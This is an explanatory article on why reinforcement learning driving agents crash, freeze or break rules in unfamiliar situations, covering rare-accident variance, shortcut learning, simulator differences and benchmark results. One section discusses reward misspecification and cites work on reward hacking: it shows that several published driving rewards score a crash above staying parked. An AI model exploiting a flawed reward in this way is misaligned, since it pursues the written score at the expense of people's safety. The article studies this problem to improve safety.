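# Unsafe behaviour of reinforcement learning driving agents in unfamiliar situations

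## How reinforcement learning agents learn to drive, and what counts as a new situation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Learning to drive this way involves far more practice and far more crashes than anyone could allow on a public road, so agents train mostly in simulation. Many drive well in the situations they trained on, but some of them collide, break traffic rules or freeze when the road, the surrounding traffic or the vehicle differs from those in training. Researchers have tried four broad remedies: more varied training, extra training on known failures, learning under explicit safety limits, and checking each action while the car drives.

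### The training loop

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, for driving that involves manoeuvres such as turning left across oncoming traffic. Every tenth of a second, the agent receives an observation containing the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, the 200 nearest pieces of lane and road edge, its own speed and size, and the next two waypoints on its route. It then takes an action by choosing a steering angle and an acceleration from a short list. The simulator moves everything forward by a tenth of a second and computes the reward, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends after 20, 30 or 40 seconds. The policy, which is the function that turns observations into actions, is a neural network with about 600,000 parameters.

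A vehicle earns 0.25 points for reaching the waypoint on the far side of the junction. It loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle, where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a weight that the simulator draws at random between 0 and 1 for each vehicle. With C = 1, a crash at 10 metres per second loses 2 points, as much as eight waypoints earn. With C = 0.1, the same crash loses 0.2 points, less than one waypoint earns, and the vehicle may drive on afterwards. Sisask and colleagues varied the weights to fill the roads with both careful and reckless drivers. The policy receives its own weights as an input (reward conditioning), so one network can drive in many styles, and for testing they set the penalty weights to the maximum. Still, any reward of this form lets other gains offset a crash, and the policy learns whatever behaviour scores highest on average.

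While the car waits for a gap it earns almost no reward, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to whether waiting was right. Training therefore aims to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the reward for reaching a waypoint five seconds away counts for about 60% of its full value. A second output of the network, the value function, estimates the discounted return from the present situation if the agent keeps following its current policy.

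Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the training algorithm in this and many other driving studies, collects a large batch of driving with the current policy, then makes the actions that turned out better than the value function predicted more probable and the others less probable. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, PPO removes any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) gives 10 or 20% as typical values for this fraction.

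### The problem in formal terms

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, μ₀, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward, μ₀ is the distribution of starting states, and γ is the discount factor. Learning searches for the policy π that maximises

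Jᴿ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

the average discounted return over the episodes that π produces.

For the left turn, P covers everything that follows the agent's decision, including how well the tyres grip and whether the oncoming driver brakes. The starting distribution μ₀ covers which junction the car is at and where the other vehicles are. A scenario is one draw of map, starting positions, goal and behaviour of other road users. The training distribution is the range of scenarios in training and how often each occurs. A policy that maximises Jᴿ is the best one for that distribution, but it isn't guaranteed to perform well on any other.

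A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost C(s, a) ≥ 0, which counts safety violations separately from reward, and a limit κ. The objective becomes

maximise Jᴿ(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ κ,

where Jᶜ is the expected cost, computed in the same way as the expected reward. Keswani and Bhattacharyya charge a cost of 2 for a collision and 2 for leaving the road, and reward progress along the route. The limit applies to an average. A policy can satisfy it and still crash in some scenarios, and the average again runs over the training distribution.

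Shields and hierarchical agents also come up often. A shield is a component between the policy and the vehicle that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe, or makes them less likely. A hierarchical agent has a high-level policy that chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and a low-level policy that carries it out with steering and pedals. A manoeuvre with its own policy and rules for starting and stopping is called an option.

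### Simulators and datasets

CARLA is the oldest of the main platforms and the only one built around realistic images. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with camera images as the main input and two towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing. Lidar and radar were added later. Agents do not have to use any of these sensors, so a poor score in CARLA may have nothing to do with vision. Sisask and colleagues, for example, tested their Tartu policies there using the positions of other vehicles and the map geometry, both read directly from the simulator, as earlier self-play work had done.

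Most of the later platforms give up photorealism to run faster. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator whose standard agent receives 240 distances to the nearest obstacles, much like a flat lidar scan with a range of 50 metres, together with its own state and a series of checkpoints. The simulator assembles maps at random from blocks such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections, and it can also import recorded maps. PufferDrive simplifies the agent's input further, to lists of nearby vehicles and road segments. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 300,000 training steps a second on a single graphics processor, which at a tenth of a second per step is about eight hours of driving every second. The reinforcement learning agent in the original CARLA study trained on about 12 days of driving, while one of the Tartu agents trained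 on 630 years' worth in a modified PufferDrive.

Much of the realism in these fast simulators comes from recorded human driving. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds 574 hours of driving from six US cities, cut into 20-second segments. Each segment gives the position of every tracked road user ten times a second, along with the map and the traffic signals. Ettinger and colleagues searched a much larger collection for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters, so left turns across traffic are more common in the dataset than in ordinary driving. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator built around the dataset, and MetaDrive and PufferDrive can also load the dataset's scenes.

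nuPlan is a dataset and a simulator together. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, recorded 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, leaving out night and heavy rain because these would have degraded their object tracking. The planner under test receives the tracked objects, the map and the traffic lights, and returns a path for the next few seconds. A separate controller does the steering.

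### Who drives the other cars

The model that controls the other vehicles, called the traffic agent, matters as much as the map. The simplest is log replay, in which each vehicle repeats its recorded trajectory whatever the driving agent does. Suppose the human driver in the recording turned left immediately, but the driving agent hesitates and turns three seconds later. An oncoming car that reached an empty junction in the recording now drives into the agent's car.

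The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) avoids this by reacting. It keeps a vehicle on its path and sets its acceleration by a formula,

dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g/s)² ],

where v is the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and g the distance the model tries to keep. The constant a sets the strongest acceleration, and δ how sharply it fades as the car nears v₀. On an empty road the car speeds up to v₀, and as s shrinks towards g it eases off and brakes. In the left turn, an IDM car brakes once the agent's car is in front of it. So log replay can count collisions that a real driver would have prevented, while IDM can hide collisions that the agent was on course to cause. In nuPlan's version pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording even when the cars react.

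Learned traffic agents are the third option. In self-play, copies of one policy drive many or all of the vehicles, as in the Tartu training. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, 2026) used self-play to train one reward-conditioned policy, then fixed the reward weights at three settings to get aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. They added a model that imitates recorded human motion to make the set of test opponents more varied.

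### Five kinds of new situation

A distribution shift is any difference between an agent's training distribution and the situations it meets later. There are quite different kinds of shift, and an agent can cope with one and fail at another.

The best-known kind of new situation is a new road layout, such as a junction with a different shape, a tighter bend or another town. Sisask and colleagues saw their policies stop halfway through tight turns in CARLA, although there was room to finish, and suspect that the Tartu map had no similar turns.

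A familiar junction can also become a new situation when rain changes its appearance or a broken-down lorry is standing in it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained agents in four kinds of weather and tested them in two others. MetaDrive can place traffic cones, barriers and stranded vehicles on its roads. How much appearance matters depends on the agent's input. An agent that receives a list of objects will not detect the rain, but it will also miss anything left off the list, which is why the Tartu agents occasionally hit light poles in CARLA.

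The behaviour of other drivers can change while the road stays the same. When a car is waiting to turn left, an oncoming driver may speed up to close the gap, or wave the car through. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention that drivers in Pittsburgh have their own customs about who goes first in a left turn, which maps don't record. In CARLA, the Tartu policies sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle, met oncoming traffic, and stopped facing a car whose controller did nothing to resolve the standoff.

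New vehicle dynamics change how the car responds to the agent's commands, and sensor noise changes what the agent observes. The same steering command turns one car more sharply than another, and wet tyres slide more easily. Sisask and colleagues varied the friction available to each vehicle in training and multiplied its steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without the hidden factors made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random errors to the lidar readings of agents that had trained without such errors.

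The last kind of new situation is a change in rules or scoring. Singapore drives on the left, for example, so right turns cross oncoming traffic. A training reward can also differ more subtly from a benchmark's rules. The Tartu reward penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes, and this accounted for most of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed. Their policies, which had trained with every stop-sign line treated as a yield line, also ran stop signs in CARLA. The violation count therefore includes both bad driving and differences in how violations are defined.

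### Timeouts, safe stops and collisions

A left turn can go wrong in several ways. The car may wait behind the line until time runs out, which fails the task but harms nobody. It may begin the turn, detect trouble and stop out of the way, which would be failing safely. It may hit the oncoming car. It may also stop across the oncoming lane, which a simulator records as "blocked" but which would be dangerous on a real road.

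Benchmark scores often don't separate safety from progress. The nuPlan closed-loop score multiplies a factor for at-fault collisions by a factor for making progress, so a planner that never moves and a planner that causes a crash can both get zero. The original CARLA tests counted an episode as a success if the car reached its goal in time, even if it had a collision on the way, which was logged but didn't end the run. Keswani and Bhattacharyya separate reward from safety cost. A timeout far from the goal lowers the reward by 5, but only crashes and leaving the road add cost. A parked car therefore has zero cost, so a cost figure means little without the success rate. Sisask and colleagues report timeouts, blocked vehicles and each type of collision separately, which is more useful than any single score.

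### Why familiar scenarios cannot expose the problem

In an open-loop test, the car follows the recorded human path whatever the planner proposes, and the score measures how close the proposals come to that path. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what happens next. A car that creeps into a junction then has to deal with being there, so only closed-loop tests can show a small error growing into a crash.

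Even a closed-loop test cannot show how an agent handles new situations if the test reuses the training scenarios. Suppose one policy for the left turn judges the speed and distance of the oncoming cars, while another has learned that at this junction the gap always comes after the third car. If they choose the same action in every state that training visits, their returns, collision rates and costs on the training scenarios are identical, and repeating the test will not distinguish them. At another junction, the policy that relies on the third car turns into traffic. Li and colleagues observed this kind of failure in MetaDrive, where agents trained on a single map did much worse on maps they had not seen.

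Testing on held-back scenarios reveals this sort of memorisation, but not dependence on features that the training and test scenarios share, which usually include the traffic model. Fu and colleagues trained an agent against IDM traffic and found that it collided in 6.5% of episodes against IDM traffic, but in 25.15% against log replay. Some of the extra collisions are the unrealistic kind that replay produces, but most probably are not, since an agent trained on replayed traffic collided in only 8.67% of episodes on the same test.

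Researchers usually test driving agents in new situations through zero-shot evaluation, which means testing them on a new dataset, map or simulator without further training. Each test shows only how agents handle the changes it includes. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained agents on Waymo scenes and tested them on nuPlan scenes, and vice versa, running both in MetaDrive. Switching datasets changed the roads and traffic density but not the vehicle or its sensors. Moving the Tartu policies to CARLA changed the roads, vehicle dynamics, other drivers and scoring at once. This made the test harder, but it also made it harder to tell which change caused a given failure.

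## Why a learned driving policy can act unsafely outside its training experience

A policy may fail in a new situation for any of four reasons. Accidents may have been too rare in training for the policy to learn from them. The training scenarios may not have shown how the world behaves outside them. The policy may rely on a pattern that does not hold in the new situation, or the reward may have matched safety only under training conditions. Many real failures probably have more than one of these causes, but distinguishing them is useful because more training fixes some and does not help with others.

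### Accidents that are too rare to learn from

Training uses a batch of episodes to estimate which adjustment to the network would raise the average return. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that rare, serious accidents make this estimate extremely noisy. They considered an agent learning to overtake. An episode without an accident has a return R between −1 and 1, depending on whether the agent got past and how smoothly. An episode has an accident with probability p, and its return is then −r. How large does r have to be?

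Accidents add −pr to the expected return. If p is one in a million and r is 100, that is −0.0001, and a policy that doubles the accident rate comes out ahead if it completes slightly more overtakes. For accidents to matter on the scale of the ordinary rewards, pr has to be about 1 or more, so r has to be at least 1/p. The variance of the return is E[R²] − (E[R])². Accidents contribute pr² to E[R²], and the mean E[R] can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). Therefore

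Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)².

With r = 1/p, the first term is 1/p and the second is just under 4. So the expected contribution of accidents stays at −1 however rare they are, while the variance grows roughly as 1/p.

If p is one in a million, the penalty is a million points, the variance is about a million and the standard deviation is about 1,000. The average return over a million episodes then has a standard error of 1,000/√1,000,000 = 1, which is as large as the effect of the accidents on that average. The chance that a million episodes contain no accident is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e, or about 37%, and a reckless policy then looks free of risk. There is exactly one accident another 37% of the time, and the average is about right. In the remaining 26% of cases there are two or more, and the average overstates the danger. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 100 million episodes.

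The standard way to reduce such noise is to subtract a baseline, as PPO does when it compares each result with the value function's prediction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that the baseline is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the same rare accidents. Counting accidents as a separate cost has the same limitation, since the expected cost also depends on events the agent rarely encounters.

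Liu and Feng (2022) generalised the argument in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They divided the training data into critical events, which carry information about safety, and normal driving, whose effect on the estimated adjustment averages out to zero. If critical events make up a share ρ of the data, an estimate from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that ignores the normal driving. This assumes that the noise is equally strong in both kinds of data, which they consider plausible early in training. The critical events have to include near misses as well as crashes, because a crash shows the agent what to avoid but not which action would have avoided it.

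How serious the problem is depends on how fast the agent can collect experience, which has changed a great deal since 2016. At PufferDrive's 300,000 steps a second, a million 20-second episodes take about 11 minutes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a much lower accident rate, around one in a billion. At that speed, a billion episodes would take about eight days, and the 100 billion needed for a standard error of 0.1 would take about two years on one graphics processor. Simulated traffic can also be less safe than real traffic, since untrained agents crash constantly and reckless opponents keep causing crashes. The difficulty returns late in training, when the policy rarely crashes and few episodes contain anything that would help it crash less.

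This weakness shows when something rare in training becomes common, for example in a city where many drivers run red lights. More training of the same sort helps slowly, because each tenfold reduction in the accident rate takes about ten times as many episodes to measure. Methods such as advantage filtering, which skips uninformative steps, can speed this up. Neither approach helps with an accident that the simulator cannot produce. More than 80% of the roughly 100 CARLA studies that Delavari and colleagues reviewed used model-free methods. An agent trained this way learns from rewards without learning to predict how the world will respond, so it learns nothing about a collision that never occurs in training.

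### What the training scenarios leave undecided

An agent can have unlimited practice in its training scenarios and still lack information it needs elsewhere. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, described this missing information as a kind of hidden state. They showed that a limited set of training scenarios turns even a fully observed task into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent doesn't see everything that determines what happens next. This happens because the agent can't tell which of several possible worlds it is in.

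Let D be everything the training scenarios reveal. Many different decision processes M agree with D but differ in situations that training never reached. P(M | D) is the probability of each, given the evidence. In what Ghosh and colleagues call the epistemic POMDP, every episode starts by drawing one M from P(M | D). The agent then acts in that M until the episode ends, seeing the ordinary state but never which M it is in. The value of a policy π is its average return over the possible worlds:

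J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D).

If the prior beliefs behind P(M | D) are right, this equals the policy's expected return in deployment. Ordinary training instead maximises the return in the training scenarios, which can lead to different actions.

In an invented example, a driving agent must choose whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car or wait. Turning scores +1 if the other car yields and −100 if it does not, while waiting always scores 0.8. Every car in training yielded, so turning always scored 0.2 more than waiting, and the agent learned to turn. It still turns on a new road, even if the evidence supports only a 95% chance that the car there will yield. At that chance, the expected score for turning is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, compared with 0.8 for waiting. Turning is better only if the chance of yielding is above 99.8%.

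Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy can be optimal in nearly every world consistent with its training and still do worse overall than choosing at random. In the example, going is the right choice in 95% of the possible worlds, but always going is a terrible policy. It is worse than tossing a coin between going and waiting, which is itself bad, with a value of about −1.6.

They also proved that the best policy overall can be one that isn't best in any single world. Suppose the car can creep forward until the other driver's reaction is clear, which scores 0.9 if the other car yields and 0.7 if it doesn't. An agent that knew the other car would yield should go, and one that knew it wouldn't should wait. An agent that doesn't know does best by creeping, which has an expected score of 0.89. Training with cars that always yield discourages this caution, because creeping then only delays the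 car.

Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to guess the category of a clothing item from a picture. The agent lost a point for each wrong guess and kept guessing until it was right or had used 20 guesses. After training on 10,000 pictures, it either named a new picture correctly on the first guess or repeated the same wrong answer until its guesses ran out. An agent that ruled out each wrong answer did as well as the trained agent on the training pictures and better on new ones. The trained agent had never needed a second guess in training, so it had not learned to make one. A driving policy without memory could freeze in a similar way. If it stops in front of an unfamiliar obstacle and nothing else moves, its observation stays the same, and so does its action.

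Further training on the same scenarios can make a policy perform worse in new ones. Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on 50 levels of a maze game, and its score on new levels fell as training continued, eventually below that of the untrained policy. With 200 levels, they compared PPO with a group of four policies, each trained on a different random sample of levels and penalised for disagreeing with the group. The group did better on new levels in three of four games and about equally well in the fourth. These are simple video games, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about driving, but the fall with 50 levels is a good reason to be cautious about training a driving policy repeatedly on the same scenarios.

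New scenarios help if they really are new. If n cars in a row have yielded, Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of how often cars yield, gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. That passes the 99.8% threshold after about 500 cars. But the rule only works if each car is an independent sample of the drivers on the new road. Five hundred cars that all run the same Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) are closer to a single sample, because they will all brake for the agent in the same way. This is one plausible reason why the agent that Fu and colleagues trained against IDM traffic collided about four times as often in replayed traffic. Unfamiliar drivers are the obvious way to expose this problem, but changing anything else that training held constant, such as tyre grip, can also expose it.

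### Shortcuts that hold only in training

A policy can use any feature of its input that correlates with high reward, even if it has nothing to do with driving well. If traffic in training is always heavy by day and light at night, the policy can use brightness to judge traffic density. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this with four tasks in CARLA. They built a regularity into each task's training scenarios and reversed it in the test.

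The researchers trained agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and with their own version, RSC-SAC. In some of the recorded states, RSC-SAC replaces one value, such as the brightness, with the value from another state that is otherwise as similar as possible. A learned model then predicts what would have happened next, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered experience. The table gives each agent's reward in the test, where 1.00 is what SAC earned under training conditions.

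| Task | In training | In the test | SAC | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Many cars by day, none in the evening | The reverse | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Behaviour | The other car always accelerates | It always slows down to block the agent | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only when the light is green | They cross when it is red | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Car type | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | The reverse | 0.63 | 1.03 |

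The recovery with RSC-SAC is good evidence that the regularity caused most of the loss, since the altered states mainly break the link between one feature and the others. The case is clearest for brightness, which has no bearing on how to drive around other cars. The largest drop, in the behaviour task, is harder to interpret because the other driver acts in the opposite way. An agent that had met only aggressive drivers might fail through the kind of uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues describe. Ding and colleagues also report reward rather than collisions, so a score of 0.56 could reflect crashes or merely slow driving. Their agents received only 12 or 24 numbers as input, and a policy that works from camera images has many more features to rely on.

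General-purpose robustness training did not solve the problem. Ding and colleagues also trained agents with random noise added to the states, which ought to make a policy less sensitive to details. In the crossing task, agents trained with Gaussian noise scored 0.47 in the test, compared with 0.81 for plain SAC. Small random errors don't produce a pedestrian who walks out on red, so the agents got no practice with that case. RSC-SAC, which alters the training data to break the regularity, also has a limit. When it altered more than 80% of the data, its policies became so conservative that they did badly in the training conditions too.

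An agent can also create a shortcut through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* and demonstrate it with a small maze. At the start, a coloured signal indicates which of two goals at the far end earns a point. The agent loses a point for reaching the other goal and 0.1 for every step. Once it has learned the shortest path to each goal, it takes one path after a green signal and the other after a purple one. Its position alone is then enough to choose the goal, so it no longer needs to remember the signal.

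Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in this maze and then put ice in the middle, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal. They could have reached every one of these positions in the original maze, but during training they had stopped visiting them after those signals, and so had stopped learning what to do there.

A driving agent could acquire a similar habit. For example, an agent might always brake early when somebody is on a crossing and otherwise keep its speed. Ten metres before the crossing, the car's speed is then a perfect sign of whether the crossing is clear, and the policy can rely on it instead of detecting pedestrians. On a wet road the brakes work less well, so the car is still moving fast at that point even though somebody is on the crossing, and the policy drives on as if it were empty. This is only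 an illustration, and the maze is far simpler than any road, but it shows how a change in the vehicle's dynamics could produce what looks like a failure to detect pedestrians.

Both kinds of shortcut fail when things that always occurred together in training no longer do. More of the same training does not correct a shortcut that relies on a regularity built into the scenarios, because no episode contradicts that regularity. It can worsen shortcuts that rely on the agent's habits, because the agent visits a narrower range of states the longer it practises. Self-play can also create a shortcut if an agent comes to depend on partners that drive exactly as it does.

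### Rewards that match safety only in training

Even an agent with plenty of relevant experience and no bad habits will only be as safe as its reward makes it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a useful definition of the problem. Let R* be the true objective and R̂ the reward that somebody wrote down to approximate it. The gap is Δ(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − R*(s, a), and the misalignment of a policy π is the average size of the gap,

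L(π) = E[ |Δ(s, a)| ],

over the states and actions that π visits. Nobody can compute this for driving, because nobody has R*. But the formula makes clear that the fit of a reward depends on where the car drives. A reward can match the true objective closely on the training roads and badly on others without anyone having changed a line of it.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 published studies and judged that at least 13 rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes, instead of the outcome itself. In ordinary traffic, an agent that changes lanes less may well be safer. But when a pedestrian near the road is behaving unpredictably, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the agent from moving over to leave more room.

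Knox and colleagues also compared three trips under each reward: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. They had enough detail to do this for nine rewards. Seven of them gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. They then calculated how risky driving could be before it scored no better than parking, by solving

p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash) = G(parked)

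for p, the share of trips that succeed, where G is the total reward for a trip. By their rough estimate, none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest still favoured driving for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. One of the nine came from a racing game, for which real-world standards are unfair, but the others did not.

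More recent rewards have similar trade-offs. Distelzweig and colleagues give their self-play agents 1 point for reaching the goal and subtract α + 0.1v for a collision, where v is the speed and α is a weight between 0 and 3. With the heaviest weight, an agent that crashes at 10 metres per second loses 4 points. If only these two terms count and a parked car scores zero, an agent that reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise crashes at that speed breaks even when p − 4(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.8. On average, driving therefore scores as well as staying parked even if one trip in five ends in a crash.

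Agents trained on such a reward don't necessarily crash on one trip in five. Fewer crashes always score higher, so training pushes the policy towards a safe way to the goal where one exists. The reward's weighting of progress against crashes matters when a new situation forces a choice between progress and safety, such as a junction where no safe gap appears. The policy then acts on a trade-off that had little effect in training.

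Other reward terms can push a car towards freezing. The reward that Distelzweig and colleagues use also penalises travelling against the direction of the lane. With the heaviest weights, doing so for three seconds at 10 metres per second subtracts about 0.8 points, nearly as much as the car gains by reaching its goal. The penalty keeps cars out of oncoming traffic on a clear road, but it also discourages a car from going round a broken-down lorry that blocks its lane, even when the other side is empty.

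Apart from the variance problem, an enormous crash penalty would teach an agent that still drives badly that it is best not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves, until it reflects real risk. Researchers have instead mostly adjusted their rewards by trial and error. All eight groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had changed the terms or weights until the trained agent drove acceptably. This process fixes only the faults that show up in the training scenarios.

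The effects of a flawed reward appear on obstructed roads, in unusually risky traffic, and wherever the rules differ from those in training, as with CARLA's stricter red-light rule. More training cannot correct the flaw, because a better-trained policy collects more of the same reward. If some of that reward comes from unsafe behaviour, the policy may become less safe.

### How imitation learning differs

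The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a network learns from recordings to produce the action a human driver took in each situation. This method needs no reward function, so it avoids the faults of a badly written one. But the network is trained on even fewer dangerous situations, since recordings of ordinary driving contain very few accidents, and it can learn shortcuts just as easily.

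When a policy learns by imitating recorded human driving, its errors can also compound. A small steering error takes the car slightly off the path that human drivers follow. The recordings have few examples from there, so the next error is likely to be larger, and the car drifts further into situations that the recordings don't cover. The developers of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, had already noticed that their training data didn't show how to get back on course, because the human drivers stayed on it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that small errors are unavoidable, because people don't always do the same thing in the same situation.

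Reinforcement learning has the advantage here. The agent trains in the states that its own actions lead to, including those that follow its mistakes, and the reward favours actions that recover from them. It can also experience dangerous situations that rarely appear in recordings. The advantage is greatest for mistakes that the agent still makes during training. Once it has stopped drifting out of its lane, it gets little further practice at returning, and a change in the vehicle or the road can make it drift again.

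Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, combined the two approaches. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning in self-play, using the positions of objects as input. A second policy, which used simple rendered images as input, then drove all the cars in the simulator while the teacher supplied the right path for every state it reached. This second policy still learned by imitation, but in states that its own driving produced. Finally, they adapted its vision to real camera images.

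Rowe and colleagues tested their self-play policies in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, against the same network designs trained on human driving. With the simpler design, which predicts a single path, the self-play policy had an average driving score of 33.2, compared with 20.7 for the human-trained policy. With a stronger design, which scores many candidate paths, self-play had a small lead, scoring 38.5 compared with 35.7 for the human-trained version, or 38.1 when that version had extra simulated data. Both designs gained most in scenarios of medium difficulty, where the stronger one scored 51.9 after self-play and 34.6 after training on human driving alone. But the stronger design scored lower after self-play than after training on human driving alone in the easiest scenarios (67.4 against 73.3) and the most difficult (21.6 against 32.5). The policies differed in their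 data as well as their training method, so the scores don't show how much of these differences comes from practising in self-generated states.

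## What tests on unfamiliar roads, rules and drivers have found

### New maps

The simplest test changes only the map and keeps the vehicle, sensors and traffic model the same. In 2021, Li and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of MetaDrive's random maps, then tested them all on new maps. Agents trained on only one map did worst. Agents trained on more maps reached their destination on more of the new maps, crashed less and left the road less often. With enough training maps, they did about as well on new maps as on the training maps. This held for both PPO and SAC.

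Li, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, had already run this experiment with PGDrive, MetaDrive's predecessor, using seven training sets ranging from one map to 1,000. As the sets grew, results got worse on the training maps and better on new maps, which one would expect if agents with few maps were partly memorising them. Practising every type of road wasn't enough either. One agent trained on 300 maps of a single block each, such as a roundabout or a ramp, and another trained on 100 maps of three blocks each, so both trained on the same number of blocks. Both mastered their own maps, but the agent trained on single blocks did worse on new three-block maps.

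Training in varied traffic also helped. A PGDrive agent trained with zero to four vehicles per 100 metres of lane did better in unfamiliar traffic than one trained only with about one. It kept this advantage at five and six vehicles per 100 metres, which neither agent had met. When Li and colleagues let agents drive on after a crash and counted the crashes, agents trained on few maps had few crashes on those maps and many on new ones. Setting an explicit limit on crashes during training led to about half as many crashes on new maps as simply penalising them, but agents still crashed more there than on the training maps.

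In all these tests, the new maps came from the same generator as the training maps, and recorded roads were harder. Li and colleagues ran the PPO agents from the MetaDrive experiment on 100 scenes from the Waymo dataset and found that training on more generated maps made no difference there. *TrafficGen* (2022), which introduced a way of generating traffic scenes from recorded driving, also reports that agents trained on MetaDrive's generated maps did very badly on recorded scenes, even though the traffic on those maps was placed by careful hand-written rules. When Li and colleagues kept the training set at 100 scenes but raised the share that came from Waymo, the agents succeeded more often on the recorded test scenes.

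The agents met new roads and new drivers at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. On MetaDrive's generated maps, the other cars followed IDM and reacted to the agent, while on the Waymo maps they replayed their recorded paths. Still, a good result on unseen maps from one generator is weak evidence of how an agent will drive on roads from anywhere else.

### Familiar roads with unfamiliar obstacles

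Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, designed a test that avoids this mixing of causes. They built 200 short routes in a large CARLA town and arranged them in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting positions, traffic and destination. One is a standard CARLA route, and the other adds a change from one of 17 new classes. For example, a deer or a crocodile crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, or the warning sign is missing from a set of roadworks. *BLUE* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, gives the formula for the relative change as

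100 × (M_changed − M_familiar) / M_familiar,

where M is a measure such as the success rate. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran eight driving systems three times each.

| System | Main input | Success on familiar routes (%) | Success on changed routes (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5 |
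| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8 |
| PDMLite-F2D | Full simulator state | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8 |

PDMLite-F2D consists of hand-written rules, which Gerstenecker and colleagues extended to cover the new situations to check that the routes were solvable. The other seven systems learned to drive, and their success rates fell by 22.8% on average, or 15 percentage points in absolute terms (from 63% to 48%).

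All seven learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Gerstenecker and colleagues cite others' strong claims about the robustness of reinforcement learning agents as a reason for building the benchmark, but they didn't test such an agent. The 22.8% is therefore useful as evidence about which shortcuts a driving network can learn, not as an estimate of how much a reinforcement learning agent would lose. PlanT 2.0 is the most relevant case because it receives a list of objects with exact positions, much as the self-play agents do.

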